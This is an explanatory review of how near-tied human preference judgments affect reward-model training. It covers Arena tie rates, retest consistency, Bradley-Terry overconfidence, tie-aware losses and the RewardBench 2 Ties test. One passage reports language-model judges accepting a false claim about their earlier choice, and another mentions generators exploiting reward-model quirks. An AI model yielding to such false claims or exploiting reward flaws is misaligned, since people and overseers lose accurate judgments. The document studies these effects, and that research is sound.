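The scale ran from −3 to 3 without a zero, so the average of three judgments could round to 0 only if the annotators disagreed about which answer was better. For example, judgments of −1, −1 and 1 average −0.33, which rounds to 0. We don't know how many of these annotators would have called the answers equal if the scale had allowed it.

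About 27% of pairs had equal scores on the separate five-point helpfulness ratings, but the overall preference still favoured one answer in 45.5% of those pairs. The researchers think this supports their view that comparisons can separate answers more finely than ratings. That is plausible, since two answers can both deserve a 3 while one is a little better.

However, each label used only the three most similar of three to five judgments, so annotators could produce much of this result even if they all saw no difference and picked "slightly better" for one side at random.

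| Annotators | Chance that the three most similar judgments all agree |
|---|---|
| 3 | 25% |
| 4 | 62.5% |
| 5 | 100% |

With five annotators, at least three must pick the same side, so the combined label is always a clear preference. The 45.5% figure is therefore weak evidence that annotators perceived real differences between equally rated answers. The same selection helps explain why agreement, measured by a weighted kappa (where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), rose from 0.49 in the raw judgments to 0.88 in the final data.

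An even preference didn't always mean equal ratings either. About a third of the pairs with an overall preference of zero had helpfulness scores at least one point apart. These made up 7.4% of all pairs. The researchers think disagreement between annotators is the likely cause.

How often annotators choose "about the same" depends on how researchers select the pairs. The 18% rate in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* is probably lower than it would be for ordinary pairs. For each participant, a language model had screened 100 pairs of answers and kept the 15 in which the participant's stored details made the largest difference between the answers.

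Chatbot Arena has the most data, but its tie rates range from about 19% to 44%.

| Votes counted | Share without a winner |
|---|---|
| Plain ties only, 2023–24 log | About 19% |
| All ties in the sample used by Xing | 31% |
| All ties between unrelated chatbots, 2023–24 log | 35% |
| All ties between two sizes of one generation, 2023–24 log | 43% |
| All ties between two versions of one model, 2023–24 log | 44% |

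The last three figures come from Bakshi and colleagues. The first is an estimate that depends on Arena's four buttons, which let voters choose either answer, a tie, or "both are bad". About 36% of votes in the log had no winner. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, found that "both are bad" made up 17.1% of votes between chatbots that hadn't changed, which leaves about 19% for plain ties. Analysts who count both buttons as ties therefore report nearly twice as many as those who count only plain ties.

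A vote for "both are bad" is a poor sign of a near-tie, because one answer may be much better than the other even when neither is good enough. The voter's standard can also change. Chen and colleagues found that, for the same pair of unchanged chatbots, the share of these votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, while the share of plain ties stayed the same. The rise also appeared when they followed individual voters over time. In 2024, the stronger chatbot's share of the decisive votes showed no trend. Voters had become harder to satisfy, but their comparisons had not changed much.

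The choice of pairs explains the rest of the range. Related chatbots tie more often, and Bakshi and colleagues found that this mostly held even among pairs whose scores were equally close. Pairs whose answers were worded more similarly also tied more often. Similar answers therefore seem to produce more ties than the chatbots' closeness in overall strength would explain.

### What a draw says about the question

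*Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found almost no relationship between how close two chatbots' scores were and how often they drew in 106,000 Arena votes. Draws were slightly less common only among the tenth of votes with the largest differences in score. If a draw meant that two chatbots were equally good, chatbots with similar scores should draw much more often than others.

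The prompt was a better predictor of draws. The researchers had GPT-4.1 grade the prompts in 3,000 votes for difficulty and subjectivity, each on a scale from 0 to 5. Draws were 1.37 times as likely for the easiest prompts and 1.35 times as likely for the most objective ones. If 35% of other votes were draws, about 48% of votes on the easiest prompts would be. Most chatbots can name the capital of France, so a draw on that question reveals little about which one is better. Intermediate grades made no significant difference, so the effect is limited to very easy and very objective prompts.

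Tang and colleagues also tested whether draws improve chatbot ratings. Rating systems normally move two chatbots' scores closer together after a draw. The researchers turned off this update in four rating systems and tested them on three sets of Arena votes, in which 30% to 40% of votes were draws. On average, the systems then predicted the next result slightly better, with relative gains of 0.5% to 3%, even though they still had to predict draws. Removing the same number of votes at random had no such benefit, so the improvement didn't come from using less data.

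This is a bigger problem for a leaderboard, which scores chatbots, than for a reward model, which scores answers. If two chatbots both answer "Paris", their answers deserve nearly equal rewards even if one chatbot is stronger overall. The draw is misleading only as evidence that the chatbots are equally capable. A draw can still be a wrong label for training a reward model if voters missed a difference between the answers, and knowing the prompt's difficulty or offering a tie button doesn't rule that out.

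### Asking the same person again

Repeating a comparison shows how much of a stated preference lasts. The table gives a breakdown of results from the three-day retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, in which participants could not see their earlier choices.

| First judgment | Pairs judged again | Preferred the same answer | Retest agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much better | 46 | 34 | 74% |
| Slightly better | 29 | 17 | 59% |
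| Total | 75 | 51 | 68% |

The overall rate matches the one for gambles in the Warwick experiment. The gap between strong and slight preferences makes sense, but the sample is too small to establish it. If both kinds were equally stable, a gap of at least 15 points in either direction would occur by chance about one time in six. The 75 judgments also come from only ten people, so one erratic participant could have a large influence.

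A reward model can predict people's choices more accurately than retest agreement suggests. If every "much better" pair had the same choice probability, 74% agreement would mean that people chose the favoured answer 85% of the time, and a model that always picked that answer would be right equally often. For slight preferences, such a model would be right 71% of the time. Both figures may be underestimates, because a switch to "about the same" counted as disagreement.

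Because agreement was low, the researchers tested their reward model only on the 291 pairs with a "much better" judgment, where it predicted 72.8% of choices. This test is cleaner, but it doesn't show how the model performs on close pairs.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many labels don't reflect preferences at all. They draw on research into non-attitudes, which are answers from people who have no opinion but reply because someone asked. The political scientist Philip Converse (1964) found that many people's answers to the same political question, asked months apart, were almost unrelated. Other opinions are real but form only when the question is asked, so they depend on what the person is thinking about at the time.

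Their main examples come from the 100-point ratings in PRISM. They found 44 cases in which someone had rated exactly the same answer to the same prompt at least 15 points apart, and sorted them by probable cause:

- **Non-attitudes (25 cases):** One person rated a routine reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.
- **Constructed preferences (14 cases):** One person gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The answer could seem balanced or evasive.
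- **Measurement errors (4 cases):** One person gave 47 and then 1 to an answer that only repeated the prompt, perhaps because they hadn't read it carefully the first time.
- **Unsettled but real opinions (1 case):** One person gave 63 and then 85 to an answer that agreed with a political statement.

These cases resemble indifference, a hard comparison and a missed difference, but the researchers inferred these causes from the content and the scores. They selected the 44 cases for being inconsistent, so the sample can't be used to estimate how common each cause is. In a wider set of 683 pairs of nearly identical items in PRISM, the same person's ratings differed by at least 15 points in 20% of pairs.

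Their second dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful prompts are, also on a 100-point scale. When two prompts had the same meaning but different wording, the same person's ratings differed by more than 30 points in 17% of cases. One annotator gave 100 to one request for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another.

Ghafouri and colleagues then removed the least consistent annotators, which changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Annotators with below-average inconsistency rated prompts as 13 points more harmful. The researchers conclude that inconsistency biases the results towards leniency. The scale may explain part of this link, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Removing annotators can also flip close majorities by chance. The researchers say nobody yet knows whether this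 kind of filtering improves a reward model.

Both datasets consist of ratings, so none of these figures measures how often people reverse a pairwise choice. If an annotator is stricter one day and rates every answer 20 points lower, the ratings change but the order of the answers does not. The Arena votes are consistent with this, since the share of "both are bad" votes rose while the results between chatbots held steady. A random reply to "Hello" would probably be just as random in a comparison, but the 20% and 17% rates don't apply to pairwise judgments.

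Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that developers repeat a small subset of items to check consistency. For pairwise data, 200 repeated pairs would be enough to estimate retest agreement to within about 7 percentage points, if the pairs came from many annotators. Swapping the positions in half the repeats would also show how much of the disagreement comes from a position effect.

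## What a Bradley-Terry model does with near-ties

A Bradley-Terry model can fit a 50-50 split of votes exactly by giving both items equal scores. Near-ties cause trouble mainly because developers usually collect only one label per pair, which isn't enough to show an even split.

### One coin flip looks like a clear preference

Suppose annotators see no difference between two answers and pick at random. The fitted gap between the answers' scores is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their votes, so a chance split of 54 to 46 in 100 labels gives a gap of 0.16. With 10,000 labels, the gap would almost always be within 0.05 of zero.

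Four labels are much less reliable. They split two to two only 37.5% of the time. Half the time they split three to one, which gives a gap of 1.1. One time in eight all four agree, and the formula has no finite solution because widening the gap always improves the fit. A single label never gives a finite solution, for the same reason.

| Reward gap in favour of the chosen answer | Loss on the recorded label | Average loss on a new coin flip |
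|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 1.55 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 2.51 |

Training reduces the values in the middle column, while the last column shows how well the model would predict another annotator's choice. A network flexible enough to memorise its training pairs can therefore learn a large score gap for a near-tie, even though the annotator's choice was nearly random.

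Two things limit this in practice. The network uses the same parameters for every pair, so random labels on similar pairs push those parameters in opposite directions and largely cancel. Developers also often train for only one pass through the data, so the network has little chance to memorise individual labels. The risk grows with repeated passes and with features that appear in only a few pairs. For example, if random labels on three pairs happen to favour answers that open with a proverb, the model may learn to reward proverbs.

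Even a small false gap can matter once a developer trains a chatbot on the rewards. In the standard method, fully optimized training would multiply the chatbot's original odds between two answers by exp(gap/β), where β is the weight of the penalty for moving away from the original model. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) used β = 0.05 in the main training experiments of *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark for reward models. At that setting, a false gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds in favor of the higher-scoring answer by 7.4, and a false gap of 1 multiplies them by almost 500 million. Training normally stops well short of full optimization, but it still pushes the chatbot towards one of two equally good answers.

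In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested how reward models score pairs that people consider tied. They trained Bradley-Terry models on two datasets with several judgments per pair, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, using either the majority label or every annotator's label separately. They also tested Skywork's 27-billion-parameter reward model, which was among the best at the time. The table gives the average probability that each model assigned to the answer it scored higher.

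| Reward model | Pairs with a clear preference | Pairs most annotators called equal |
|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, majority labels | 79% | 66% |
| MultiPref, every label | 67% | 58% |
| HelpSteer2, majority labels | 75% | 67% |
| HelpSteer2, every label | 72% | 63% |
| Skywork, tested on MultiPref | 84% | 76% |

The models' predictions are less lopsided for ties, but still far from even. A probability of 66% corresponds to a score gap of about 0.7, and Skywork's 76% to about 1.2. These probabilities can't fall below 50%, so small random errors in either direction would also raise them, but not to 76%.

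Training on every label lowers the MultiPref figure for ties from 66% to 58%, but it also lowers the figure for clear preferences. Converted to reward gaps, both fall by about half, so the model has mostly become less confident on all pairs, not just ties.

The same study found that reward gaps were about as large when annotators disagreed outright as when they agreed on a winner. To address this, the study used models trained to predict a range of rewards for each answer. These models scored 0.16 higher at telling disputed pairs from agreed ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

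### The accuracy ceiling

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of held-out pairs on which it gives the chosen answer the higher score. Near-ties limit how high this can go. If 30% of pairs are coin flips and people choose the favoured answer 90% of the time on the rest, the best possible accuracy is

0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 90% = 78%.

If a developer drops test pairs whose labels are effectively coin flips, the highest accuracy a reward model can reach rises to 90%, but the model itself does not improve.

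Accuracy also can't reveal false confidence. Imagine two reward models that both correctly assign a 90% probability to the favoured answer in every clear pair. The first gives the coin-flip pairs a gap of zero, while the second gives them a gap of 3 in a random direction. Both will be right about 78% of the time (counting the first model's ties as half right), but the first has an average loss of 0.44 and the second 0.69. Predicting 50% for every pair would also give a loss of 0.69.

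A model's agreement with annotators' labels can have a ceiling even if no pair is an exact tie. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) works through a case in which the answers' true scores follow a normal distribution and annotators make more mistakes on closer pairs. At one setting, annotators label only 67.5% of pairs correctly, so a model that ranked every pair correctly would match 67.5% of their labels.

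### Swapped choices and flipped labels

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) ran three experiments on how firmly people and language-model judges hold their choices and how reward models respond to wrong labels. In the first experiment, 50 people recruited through Prolific each compared 20 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human preferences from Anthropic. After half of the choices, a new page showed the chosen answer and asked for a written justification. Four times per person, the page secretly showed the rejected answer instead, under the words "You selected this response as the better one."

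Participants failed to point out the swap in 182 of 200 cases (91%). Wu used language models to sort the justifications by which answer they described, then checked the results by hand.

| Justification | Cases |
|---|---|
| Pointed out the swap | 18 (9%) |
| Described the answer originally chosen | 69 (34.5%) |
| Described the swapped-in answer | 42 (21%) |
| Too vague to tell | 71 (35.5%) |

One participant had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. When the page showed the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet, the participant praised that answer as specific and accurate.

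The 91% figure is not an error rate for preference labels, because the swap came after the choice and left the original label unchanged. Ordinary labelling doesn't include such a swap. Someone can have a good reason for choosing an answer and still miss the substitution, because they trust the page or have stopped reading carefully. Others may notice but not complain. In 38% of the unnoticed swaps, the justification still matched the original choice, so participants remembered something about it. Participants didn't choose a second time, so the experiment doesn't measure retest agreement. They also didn't rate how strong their preferences were, so we can't tell whether the unnoticed swaps were mostly near-ties.

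The swaps show that a plausible justification is weak evidence that someone considered their choice. Participants' choices matched the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, which is more direct evidence about the labels. If every pair had the same choice probability, this agreement rate would mean that people chose the favoured answer about 67% of the time.

In the second experiment, Wu falsely told 15 language-model judges that they had chosen the other answer. Nine of them almost always corrected this claim when their earlier reasoning was still in the conversation. When Wu removed that reasoning, one of the nine, DeepSeek-R1, accepted the claim 52% of the time.

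In the third experiment, Wu reversed a random share of the labels in 160,800 HH-RLHF pairs, then trained two reward models on them for one pass, DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma 2 (2 billion). Wu then measured the average reward gap between the chosen and rejected answers on 8,552 untouched test pairs.

Reversing 16.3% of labels halved this gap for DeBERTa, and reversing 32.6% halved it for Gemma. Accuracy changed much less. DeBERTa's fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels reversed, 2.5 points with 20% and 4.5 points with 30%, and it dropped to chance at 50%.

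We would expect this difference from the Bradley-Terry formula. If annotators prefer A 73% of the time and a fifth of the labels are reversed, the recorded rate is 0.8 × 73% + 0.2 × 27% = 64%. The fitted gap shrinks from 1 to 0.57, but A is still ahead. For close pairs, reversing a share s of the labels multiplies the gap by about 1 − 2s, so reversing a quarter of them would halve it. Larger gaps halve at a smaller share of reversed labels, which is consistent with DeBERTa's result. Gemma's gap shrank more slowly than an exact fit would allow, so the formula doesn't fully describe what a network learns in one pass.

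A coin flip is right half the time, so reversing a label does more damage than replacing it with a coin flip. Reversing 16.3% of labels at random is equivalent to replacing about a third of them with coin flips. Wu's reversals affected pairs of every kind, whereas random labels on a true tie hide no preference. A dataset in which a third of pairs are near-ties therefore hasn't necessarily lost half its signal.

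The results also suggest that one pass of training largely avoids the overconfidence described above. As Wu reversed more labels, the models made fewer confident correct predictions, but the number of confident wrong predictions did not increase. The correlation between an answer's length and its reward also rose, from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.29 with 30% reversed.

To measure the effect on answers a user would see, Wu had a chatbot write 64 answers to each of 200 prompts and used each reward model to select the best. The benefit of selection fell as more labels were reversed and disappeared when half were reversed. Accuracy had also fallen to chance at that point, although Wu presents the decline as damage that standard accuracy checks would miss. Wu scored the selected answers with the reward model trained on clean labels, so the test measured agreement with that model, not with people.

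Wu reversed the labels on the 30% of pairs with the largest reward gaps in one test and the 30% with the smallest in another. Surprisingly, most of the signal survived when the clear pairs were reversed, but little did when the close ones were. After the close pairs were reversed, DeBERTa ranked 40% of test pairs differently from the model trained on the original labels, compared with 23% after the clear pairs were reversed.

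If the labels on close pairs were random, reversing them would change nothing, because they would still be random. The result therefore suggests that these labels contain a lot of information. It is hard to explain why reversing the clearest 30% did so little, and Wu doesn't describe how the gaps used to sort the training pairs were calculated. The test also reversed every label in the group, which is much more systematic than the mistakes annotators make on near-ties.

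### Models with a third outcome

If annotators can answer "about the same", developers can fit a model that predicts ties. Two extensions of Bradley-Terry are common. The Rao-Kupper model, from 1967, assumes that a judge declares a tie when the difference they perceive is below a threshold α. If d is A's reward minus B's,

P(A wins) = σ(d − α), P(B wins) = σ(−d − α),

and the remaining probability goes to a tie. Davidson's model, from 1970, makes the three outcomes proportional to

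- **A wins:** exp(d/2)
- **tie:** 2ν
- **B wins:** exp(−d/2)

where ν sets how common ties are. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, chose the parameters so that equally good answers tie half the time, which requires α = log 3 and ν = 1. The table uses the same values.

| Reward gap d | Rao-Kupper: A wins, tie, B wins | Davidson: A wins, tie, B wins |
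|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25%, 50%, 25% | 25%, 50%, 25% |
| 1 | 48%, 42%, 11% | 39%, 47%, 14% |
| 2 | 71%, 25%, 4% | 53%, 39%, 7% |
| 3 | 87%, 11%, 2% | 67%, 30%, 3% |

Whether a developer can safely delete ties depends on the model. Under Davidson's model, the odds of A beating B after ties are deleted are exp(d), as in Bradley-Terry, so the fitted gap is unchanged. Under Rao-Kupper, deleting ties turns a true gap of 1 into a fitted gap of about 1.5.

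Forcing people to choose has the opposite effect. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (Liu, Ge and Zhu, 2024) assumes that the Rao-Kupper model holds and that people who would have declared a tie pick at random. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these labels then underestimates every gap. At α = log 3, a true gap of 1 becomes 0.77 and a true gap of 3 becomes 2.54. This shrinkage follows the same formula as shrinkage from a position effect in balanced data, with α in place of the lean b. For close answers, the gap is multiplied by 1 − T², where T is the share of comparisons between equally good answers that would be ties.

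Liu and colleagues call this a bias and propose a correction to the training loss, but it is a bias only if the developer wants the Rao-Kupper scores. For an individual pair, the smaller gap correctly predicts how often people choose A when forced to choose. The correction also requires α, which the developer can't estimate reliably from forced choices alone.

During training, a "tie" label pulls the gap between the two answers' scores towards zero. At a gap of 1, the strength of this pull is 0.37 under Rao-Kupper, 0.12 under Davidson, and 0.23 if the tie counts as half a vote for each side. A forced choice for the higher-scoring answer would widen the gap with a strength of 0.27.

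*Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested the Rao-Kupper loss on human tie labels. The dataset has 182,000 comparisons between AI-generated videos, and annotators could declare a tie on visual quality, motion or fit to the prompt. The researchers trained one reward model with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss and another with the Rao-Kupper loss. On held-out comparisons, the ordinary model gave many tied pairs sizeable score gaps, while the Rao-Kupper model put most ties near zero and kept large gaps for clear wins. *Reward Lightning* (2026) uses the same loss with the same tie setting.

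Chen and colleagues tested the effect of training a chatbot on near-tied pairs with DPO. For translation, they generated 32 versions of each sentence and scored them automatically. They paired the best version with the worst to make a clear pair, and the two versions closest in score to make a tied pair. Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO, with the higher-scoring version as the winner, made the translations worse. The same happened with summaries. Performance didn't suffer in this way when they labelled these pairs as ties and used the Rao-Kupper or Davidson loss.

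Including ties also kept the trained model closer to the original. In DPO, the loss on a pair with a true 50-50 split is lowest when the relative probability of the two answers stays the same as in the original model, so ties discourage unnecessary changes. But these ties came from automatic scores, so the experiment doesn't show whether ties in human judgments would have the same effect.

A single tie setting for all pairs may be too simple for human votes. Bakshi and colleagues fitted Davidson's model to the Arena votes and estimated that the tie term was 1.40 times as large for two versions of one chatbot as for unrelated chatbots. Votes between such versions were also more lopsided when voters did pick a winner. A Rao-Kupper model with one threshold could fit the extra ties only by moving the two scores closer together, and would then underestimate how often the better version wins.

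### Margins, weights and softened labels

Annotators who can't declare a tie may still be able to say that one answer is only slightly better. *HelpSteer2-Preference* compared two ways of using this information. Let m be 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better", and let d be the chosen answer's reward minus the rejected one's. The losses are

- **regular:** −log σ(d)
- **margin:** −log σ(d − m)
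- **scaled:** −m × log σ(d)

The margin loss trains the model toward a larger score gap when the preference is stronger. But even a "slightly better" label pushes the scores apart harder than under the regular loss. When the scores are equal, the gradient on the score gap has magnitude 0.73 instead of 0.50. This makes the model more overconfident on near-ties that have only one label, although the gaps on clear pairs grow even more.

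The scaled loss counts each "much better" label three times. If six annotators find A much better and four find B slightly better, the regular loss is lowest at a gap of log(6/4), or 0.4, and the scaled loss at log(18/4), or 1.5. Near-ties therefore have less influence on the parameters they share with clear pairs. However, if a pair has only a single "slightly better" label, the scaled loss still keeps falling as the gap grows, so no finite gap is best.

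The researchers trained models with each of the three losses, starting from either an ordinary language model or one already trained to predict helpfulness ratings, and tested them on RewardBench. The Chat-Hard section of RewardBench contrasts good answers with great ones.

| Loss | Ordinary start: overall | Ordinary start: Chat-Hard | Start from ratings: overall | Start from ratings: Chat-Hard |
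|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 91.5 | 80.3 | 92.7 | 82.9 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 78.5 | 93.0 | 83.8 |
| Scaled | 92.7 | 83.5 | 93.7 | 85.7 |

The scaled loss did best from both starting points, and its advantage was larger on Chat-Hard, but the overall gain was only about one point. The researchers had already removed the 22% of pairs with an average preference of zero, so the comparison is better evidence about how to weight mild and strong preferences than about how to handle ties. *HelpSteer2-Preference* also trained models on the same annotations to write out a comparison before choosing a winner, but these scored lower, at 90.0 or below.

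Label smoothing puts a limit on what a single label can do. The developer treats each label as if it had a small probability ε of being wrong:

−(1 − ε) × log σ(d) − ε × log σ(−d).

This loss is smallest at a gap of log((1 − ε)/ε). With ε = 0.1, the gap for a memorised coin flip therefore settles at 2.2 instead of growing without limit, but this is still far from zero. Smoothing also shrinks gaps that are correct. With many labels per pair, a true gap of 3 becomes 1.8 and a true gap of 1 becomes 0.8.

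Lian, Zhong and colleagues (2025) smoothed only the ties in *SoliReward*, setting ε to 0.5 for pairs in which both videos met a quality standard and to zero for pairs in which only one did. The loss on a tie is then smallest when the two scores are equal. They wanted to stop the reward model from scoring a few acceptable videos much higher than others because of some irrelevant feature, which a video generator could then exploit. They left out pairs of failed videos, arguing that one may be much worse than the other. For the same reason, counting Arena's "both are bad" votes as ties could teach a reward model that a mediocre answer is no better than a terrible one.

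Another approach changes the curve that turns reward gaps into probabilities. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026) replaces the logistic curve with one learned from the data. The learned curve can have flat stretches, so the model can predict exactly 50% for two options with different scores when there is too little data to rank them.

### Dropping close pairs

The simplest remedy is to delete the near-ties. Meta did this for the DPO stage of Llama 3, according to a passage that Chen and colleagues quote, keeping pairs in which the chosen answer was better or significantly better and discarding pairs of similar answers.

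Their own experiments support this when the alternative is ordinary DPO with a forced winner. Removing the closest 15% of summary pairs improved the results. A label that is right only slightly more than half the time adds noise, and a network can waste capacity memorising it.

Deleting these pairs has three drawbacks. The first is that some of them contain fine distinctions, such as a small factual slip in an otherwise identical answer. Wu's reversal of close pairs suggests this, as does the finding in *HelpSteer2-Preference* that annotators often preferred one of two equally rated answers, although both results have weaknesses. Losing these distinctions may matter more as chatbots improve, because a reward model trained only on easy contrasts may be unable to rank two strong answers.

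Deleting ties also removes the evidence that two answers are equal. Nothing in the remaining data then keeps their scores close, so false gaps can appear, as they did between tied videos under the ordinary loss. If the Rao-Kupper model is right, deleting ties also exaggerates the gaps between the answers that remain.

The case for deletion is therefore strongest when annotators had to pick a winner and didn't say how sure they were. If they could answer "about the same", a loss function that handles ties can use that answer without treating either response as the winner. If they graded the strength of their preference, giving weak preferences less weight keeps some of the information. None of these methods can recover a difference that the annotators missed.

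Lian and colleagues avoid close comparisons at the labelling stage. Their annotators judge one video at a time as a pass or a fail, and the researchers then pair passes with failures, even from different prompts. Five annotators agreed more on these judgments than on direct comparisons (kappa 0.49 against 0.35). One reason to mix prompts, given in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, is that answers to different prompts tend to differ more in reward. But the model can't learn from a pass-or-fail label which of two passing answers is better.

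### Tests on equally good answers

Most benchmarks have a right answer for every pair, so they can't penalise a reward model for scoring equally good answers differently. The Ties part of RewardBench 2 is an exception. It has 102 prompts, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", each with several correct answers and several wrong ones.

The score combines two tests. Every correct answer should score higher than every wrong one, and the gap between the lowest correct score and the highest wrong score should exceed the gap between the highest and lowest correct scores. Suppose a reward model gives the correct answers "red" and "green" 4 points and 1 point, and the wrong answer "brown" 0.5. It passes the first test but fails the second, because green leads brown by only 0.5 points while red leads green by 3. The Allen Institute for AI, which runs the leaderboard, says the aim is to separate right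 answers more strongly from wrong ones than from each other.

Malik and colleagues published scores for the leading models in 2025. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) adds results for much smaller ones, including the two ordinary reward models in the last rows of the table.

| Model | Ties score |
|---|---|
| LMUnit, Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters (a language-model judge) | 90.6 |
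| Allen Institute reward model, Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 88.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 81.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 67.7 |
| Baseline reward model, Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 6.1 |
| Baseline reward model, Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 5.5 |

Large models can therefore do well on these questions, while small ones nearly always fail. A model may score low because it doesn't know which answers are correct, rather than because it separates equal answers too strongly. The models also differ in training data, so size isn't the only possible cause.

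Training data made a large difference in one controlled comparison. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on two collections of preferences, separately and together. The best model trained on one collection scored 62.4 on Ties, the best trained on the other scored 56.0, and the best trained on both scored 87.6.

They also varied the number of passes through the data, which provides a partial check on the overconfidence problem:

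| Learning rate (size of each training step) | One pass | Two passes | Three passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 45.5 | 48.8 | 50.2 |
| 0.000003 | 51.7 | 56.1 | 58.2 |
| 0.00002 | 40.3 | 35.8 | 31.1 |

With large steps, more passes over the data lowered the Ties score, as would happen if the model were memorising labels. More passes helped when the steps were smaller, so repeating the data is not harmful in itself. The average over all parts of the benchmark also fell with large steps, so the decline may reflect general overfitting more than a problem with ties. The preference labels in this experiment came from GPT-4o, not from people.

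We don't yet know whether a good Ties score leads to a better chatbot. Across 113 reward models, the overall RewardBench 2 score was a good predictor of how well a reward model picked the best of 16 answers, but the Ties score was a weaker predictor. Malik and colleagues point out that the tasks they used don't test the ability that Ties measures. For example, a chatbot that always answers "red" when asked to name a color would get full marks on accuracy, and only a test of variety would reveal the problem.

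*VERA* (2026) tests language-model judges that select an answer without scoring it, and warns that their results on Ties are not comparable with the published figures, which take into account the size of the gaps between scores.

The answers in this benchmark are equal because they are all correct. For pairs of long replies that people find equally helpful, the 66% to 76% predictions on human-judged ties in MultiPref are more relevant. Some benchmarks instead treat fewer ties as better, including *IdeaReward* (2026), which scores research ideas. It reports that judges limited to whole-number ratings often gave equal scores to more than 40% of pairs, while its own models did so for about 1% or less. Fine-grained scores are useful if the ideas differ in quality, but a model could also lower its tie rate by adding random decimals to its scores.
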